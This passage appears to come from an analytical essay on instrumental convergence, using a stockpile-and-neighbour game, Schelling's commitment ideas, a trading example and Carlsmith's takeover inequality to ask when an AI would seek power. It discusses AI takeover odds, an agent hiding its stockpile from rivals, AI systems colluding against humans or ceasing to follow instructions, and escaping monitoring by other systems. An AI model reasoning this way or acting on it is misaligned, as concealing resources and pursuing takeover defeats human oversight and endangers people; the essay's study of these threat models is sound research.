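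A stockpile can also deter attacks. If holding six units helped the agent defend itself and raised the neighbour's losses in an attack from 3 to 5, the neighbour would wait, and the extra units would do no harm.

### When throwing the stockpile away helps

Suppose the agent has free disposal in the ordinary sense, meaning it can throw away any number of units instantly and without penalty. It gets 10 if it dumps the four extra units before the neighbour decides whether to attack, but still only 4 if it waits until the attack has begun.

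The neighbour also has to know about the disposal. Suppose it saw the extra units arrive but can't see whether the agent has dumped them, and it assigns probability q to the agent still having them. The neighbour loses 4q on average by waiting, so it attacks if q is above 3/4.

An announcement may not lower q. Suppose the extra units are slightly useful after all, adding 0.4 to the agent's result if nobody attacks. If the neighbour does attack, the agent gets 4 whether or not it kept them. Secretly keeping the units is therefore never worse for the agent than dumping them, and it is better if there is no attack. A neighbour who works this out will expect the agent to keep them, and will attack.

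Finally, the disposal has to be hard to reverse. If the agent pours the units into a pit in full view but can pump them out the next day, the neighbour is in as much danger as before. Some chance of recovery is acceptable. If the agent recovers the units with probability r, the neighbour's expected loss from waiting is 4r, so it waits as long as r is below 3/4. But a more capable agent may find this condition harder to meet, because an agent that can easily replace its stock gives up little by throwing it away.

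Free disposal in the ordinary sense doesn't guarantee that an agent can discard its surplus early, openly and for good. As with temptation, ignoring the surplus is worse than discarding it. The agent gets 4 if it ignores the extra units and 10 if it discards them under those three conditions. When it can do so, the copying argument works again. An agent with six units can discard four before anyone reacts and do as well as an agent with two, provided others don't treat it worse for having had more.

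### Gaining by giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling studied many situations in which one side gains by giving up some of its freedom. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he quotes his statement of the idea from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960): "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The same passage mentions burning bridges. An enemy may keep advancing on an army that has a bridge behind it, because it expects the army to retreat. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to expect a fight and may stop.

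Lecture slides from the University of Helsinki (2005) apply the idea to the sale of a car. The seller agrees to pay a third party 5,000 if the car sells for less than 10,000. Suppose the car is worth 6,000 to the seller and 12,000 to the buyer. Without the agreement, the seller would accept 7,000 rather than lose the sale, so the buyer can insist on that price. With it, a sale at 7,000 would leave the seller with 2,000, so the buyer has to offer at least 10,000.

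According to the slides, the first side to commit publicly and inform the other side wins. It should then shut down communication so that it can't hear a competing commitment. If both sides commit at the same time, they can't trade.

Much the same conditions apply here as for the stockpile. The 2005 Nobel Prize announcement, as quoted by Indiana University, credits Schelling with showing that a party can strengthen its position by "overtly worsening its own options". The worsening has to be overt because an army that burned its bridge in secret would lose its retreat without deterring the enemy.

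Being able to accept a low price harms the seller for a different reason than the stockpile harms the gate agent, though. The seller would have accepted 7,000, and so does better without that option, just as a diner who would give in to cake does better if it isn't on the menu. The gate agent would never have used its extra units, which harmed it only because the neighbour couldn't be sure of that. Self-control would therefore help the seller, but it would help the gate agent only if the neighbour could observe it.

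### A trader who gains by destroying goods

Other people's reactions can make a surplus harmful even when nobody is hostile or afraid. Aumann and Peleg (1974), in *A note on Gale's example*, describe a trader, Alice, who gains by destroying half of what she owns. She starts with 20 units of good x, and Bob starts with 10 units of good y. They trade at the price where supply equals demand, and Alice ends up with 4 units of x and 2 of y. If she destroys 10 units of x before trading, she ends up with 5 units of each.

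Both traders have the same tastes, and they want the two goods in balance, so a good loses value quickly when it is plentiful. One utility function that produces these figures is −1/x² − 1/y². With this function, the price of x, measured in units of y, is

(total y ÷ total x)³

A unit of x is worth (1/2)³ = 1/8 of a unit of y when there are 20 units of x and 10 of y, and one unit of y when there are 10 of each. By destroying half of her stock of x, Alice multiplies the price of x by eight, which makes the remaining half worth four times as much as the original stock.

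Because the traders have the same tastes, each gets a share of both goods in proportion to their wealth. At first Alice's stock is worth 2.5 units of y and Bob's is worth 10, so she gets a fifth of each good, which is 4 units of x and 2 units of y. After the destruction, 10 of the original 20 units of x remain and both stocks are worth 10 units of y. Alice now gets half of each good, so she ends up with more of both, at 5 units of x and 5 units of y.

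| Units of x Alice keeps | Price of x in units of y | Value of her stock in units of y | Her share of all goods | What she ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 20% | 4 x and 2 y |
| 15 | 0.30 | 4.4 | 31% | 4.6 x and 3.1 y |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 50% | 5 x and 5 y |
| 7 | 2.9 | 20.4 | 67% | 4.7 x and 6.7 y |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 80% | 4 x and 8 y |

With this utility function, Alice does best by keeping about seven units of x. Above that amount, her shadow price for x is negative, even though its market price never is. Bob loses when Alice destroys x. He gets 16 units of x and 8 of y if she destroys nothing, but only 5 of each if she destroys ten units of x.

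If Alice can destroy goods before trading starts, having 20 units of x makes her no worse off than having 10. Locking 10 units in a shed might not work as well, because after trading she would have 15 units of x, including those in the shed, and 5 of y, and would want to sell more x. If Bob knew about the shed, he might do better to wait for the price to fall. But if he didn't know, she would gain more by hiding the units than by destroying them.

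### Other agents in the regional model

In the regional model, nobody can react to the resources the agent holds. If people live in region 2, the transition function can include their response to what the agent does there, but not to its stockpile or to news that it has just stripped region 1.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can handle other agents only by assuming that the agent has general methods for predicting the results of its actions in each region, whoever lives there. They suggest that a framework for agents that reason about one another might help extend the model to competition over resources.

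Better prediction alone would not solve the problem, because the neighbour in the stockpile game is already completely predictable and its response still depends on the agent's pool. To represent such a neighbour, the transition function would need the whole pool as an input, much as it needed the idle items when they did damage.

Theorem 3 would then need the same larger margin as in that case, Δuᵢ + 2D, where D is now the most that reactions to extra items can change the combined value of the other regions. This margin would still not be enough if reactions made a plan infeasible, and an attack that destroys the agent's stock could easily do that. If a rival can reduce the agent from its best outcome to its worst, D is at least as large as any possible gain, so the condition can never hold.

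The resentment and competition that Gallow mentions are milder than an attack, and they arise when an agent has more options than others. Relative holdings also matter in the stockpile game. Suppose the neighbour also received four units and used them to guard the well, cutting its chance of losing the well to 10%. The neighbour would then lose only 0.8 on average by waiting, so it would leave the agent alone.

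People also have less reason to object to an agent's power if it doesn't reduce their own. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them asked for. Each friend has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. But if agents want different things and won't defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it.

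### The chance of success

Gallow says the chance of failure is another reason not to pursue something useful. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and would probably fail.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, makes a similar point about AI systems that might try to take over the world. Whether an attempt is rational depends on how the system's best takeover plan compares with its best alternative. Carlsmith lists five factors, which fit into one inequality. The system attempts a takeover if

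p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > S

Here p is the agent's chance of success, A is the value it places on having taken over, and I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over. F is the value of trying and failing, and S is the value of the best alternative. Other agents' reactions can lower p, F and A. Carlsmith observes that someone who would like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom may not want to rule it if they must first destroy it with nuclear weapons.

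The inequality puts a strict limit on agents that are already nearly satisfied. Arbital's button-pressing agent, for example, could raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 with the energy of another star. Suppose that seizing the star might provoke an attack, and that the agent would then lose the button for certain. With S = 0.999, A = 0.9999 and both I and F equal to 0, the agent should try only if p is above

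0.999 ÷ 0.9999 ≈ 0.9991

A 0.1% chance of provoking a successful attack is therefore enough to make it leave the star alone.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for existential risk from AI relies heavily on takeover being very easy. If success is almost certain, F hardly matters. If there are many ways to succeed, the system can probably find one it doesn't mind, so I is small. Even a slight preference for having taken over is then enough reason to try. Carlsmith cites Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has succeeded. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of this example shows that Bostrom imagines takeover having almost no downside for the AI.

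### Agents too strong to fear a reaction

An agent far stronger than everyone else might have no reason to worry about how they react. If the neighbour's attack couldn't harm the gate agent, the agent would get 10 with or without the extra units, so it wouldn't have to hide them or throw them away. In the repaired version of Theorem 3, D would then be zero, which restores the original condition.

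Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let an agent dominate the world completely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the idea to answer Waser and Hall, who argue that trade and cooperation are also convergent instrumental goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent will trade with humans while trade is the easiest way to get resources from them, which is a reasonable assumption if the agent isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But an agent with a decisive strategic advantage might gain far more by rearranging the region where humans live, for instance by covering it with robotic laboratories that humans couldn't stop. It would readily do so unless its goals gave it a reason not to.

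The regional model can't show how an agent would reach this position. Nobody in the model can react to the agent's pool of resources, so in that respect the agent is already there at the first time step, however few resources it has. The theorems are therefore a better fit for an agent that has already won than for one that is still competing.

Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can do no better than absolute power. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, so most agents would want it unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it had very large downsides. But in a world with many powerful agents, like the human world today, even the strongest can't expect anything close to absolute power,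 and pursuing it is risky and rules out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet private life. Instrumental convergence may then be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent is to seek power if its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it worse off. Suppose, as a simple case, that there are n possible outcomes, and we draw the agent's utility for each independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent does nothing, it gets outcome 1. If it tries for absolute power, it gets its favourite outcome with probability p and a utility of 0 otherwise.

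Let m be the utility of the best outcome other than outcome 1. The agent tries if outcome 1 is worth less than pm, which has probability pm. On average, m is (n − 1)/n, so the overall probability that the agent tries is

p(n − 1)/n

With 100 outcomes, 99% of agents try if success is certain, and about half try if the chance of success is 50%. If failure returned the agent to outcome 1, 99% would try however small the chance of success. The share of agents that try therefore depends both on how often rivals can stop an attempt and on what they do to the agent after it fails.

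### Before the agent has the advantage

While an agent is still gathering the resources it needs to become stronger than everyone else, others can stop it, so the reply that superior strength protects it doesn't cover this period. Disposing of resources doesn't help either, because the ones that alarm its rivals are the ones it needs to become stronger than them.

In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that even if AI capabilities rise quickly, somewhat weaker AI systems will already exist when the first superintelligent agent arrives. Earlier systems at the same project may have improved its security and may be monitoring the new agent. Systems at other projects will also be advancing quickly, unless development has become very centralised. Carlsmith still finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive strategic advantage if progress were extremely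 fast.

The length of this period matters because small risks add up. Suppose an agent needs ten acquisitions, and each has a 5% chance of provoking an attack that ruins it. Its chance of completing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the simple case with 100 outcomes, about 59% of agents would still try. The agent with the button would try only if the risk at each step were below about 1 in 11,000. If one step with a 5% risk brought the same gain, about 94% of agents in the simple case would try, but the agent with the button still would not.

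However, not seeking power may also be dangerous, because a rival could gain the advantage first and shut the agent down. If the agent expects this, its best alternative to seeking power is worth less, so it will accept a lower chance of success. Suppose A is 10 and both I and F are 0. If S is 9, the agent needs a 90% chance of success to justify seeking power, but if competition reduces S to 5, it needs only 50%. Rivals can therefore give an agent more reason to gather resources even when they make gathering them more dangerous.

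Other AI systems may also fail to restrain the agent. Carlsmith warns that they could cooperate with it against humans, or each stop following human instructions for its own reasons. But if they cooperated, the agent would have to share whatever they gained with systems that have different goals.

An agent that fears a reaction might also gather resources in secret. In the stockpile game, a neighbour that can't see the agent's stock waits if it thinks the agent is less than 75% likely to have the extra units. The threat of attack then gives the agent a reason to hide its stockpile, but not necessarily to forgo it.
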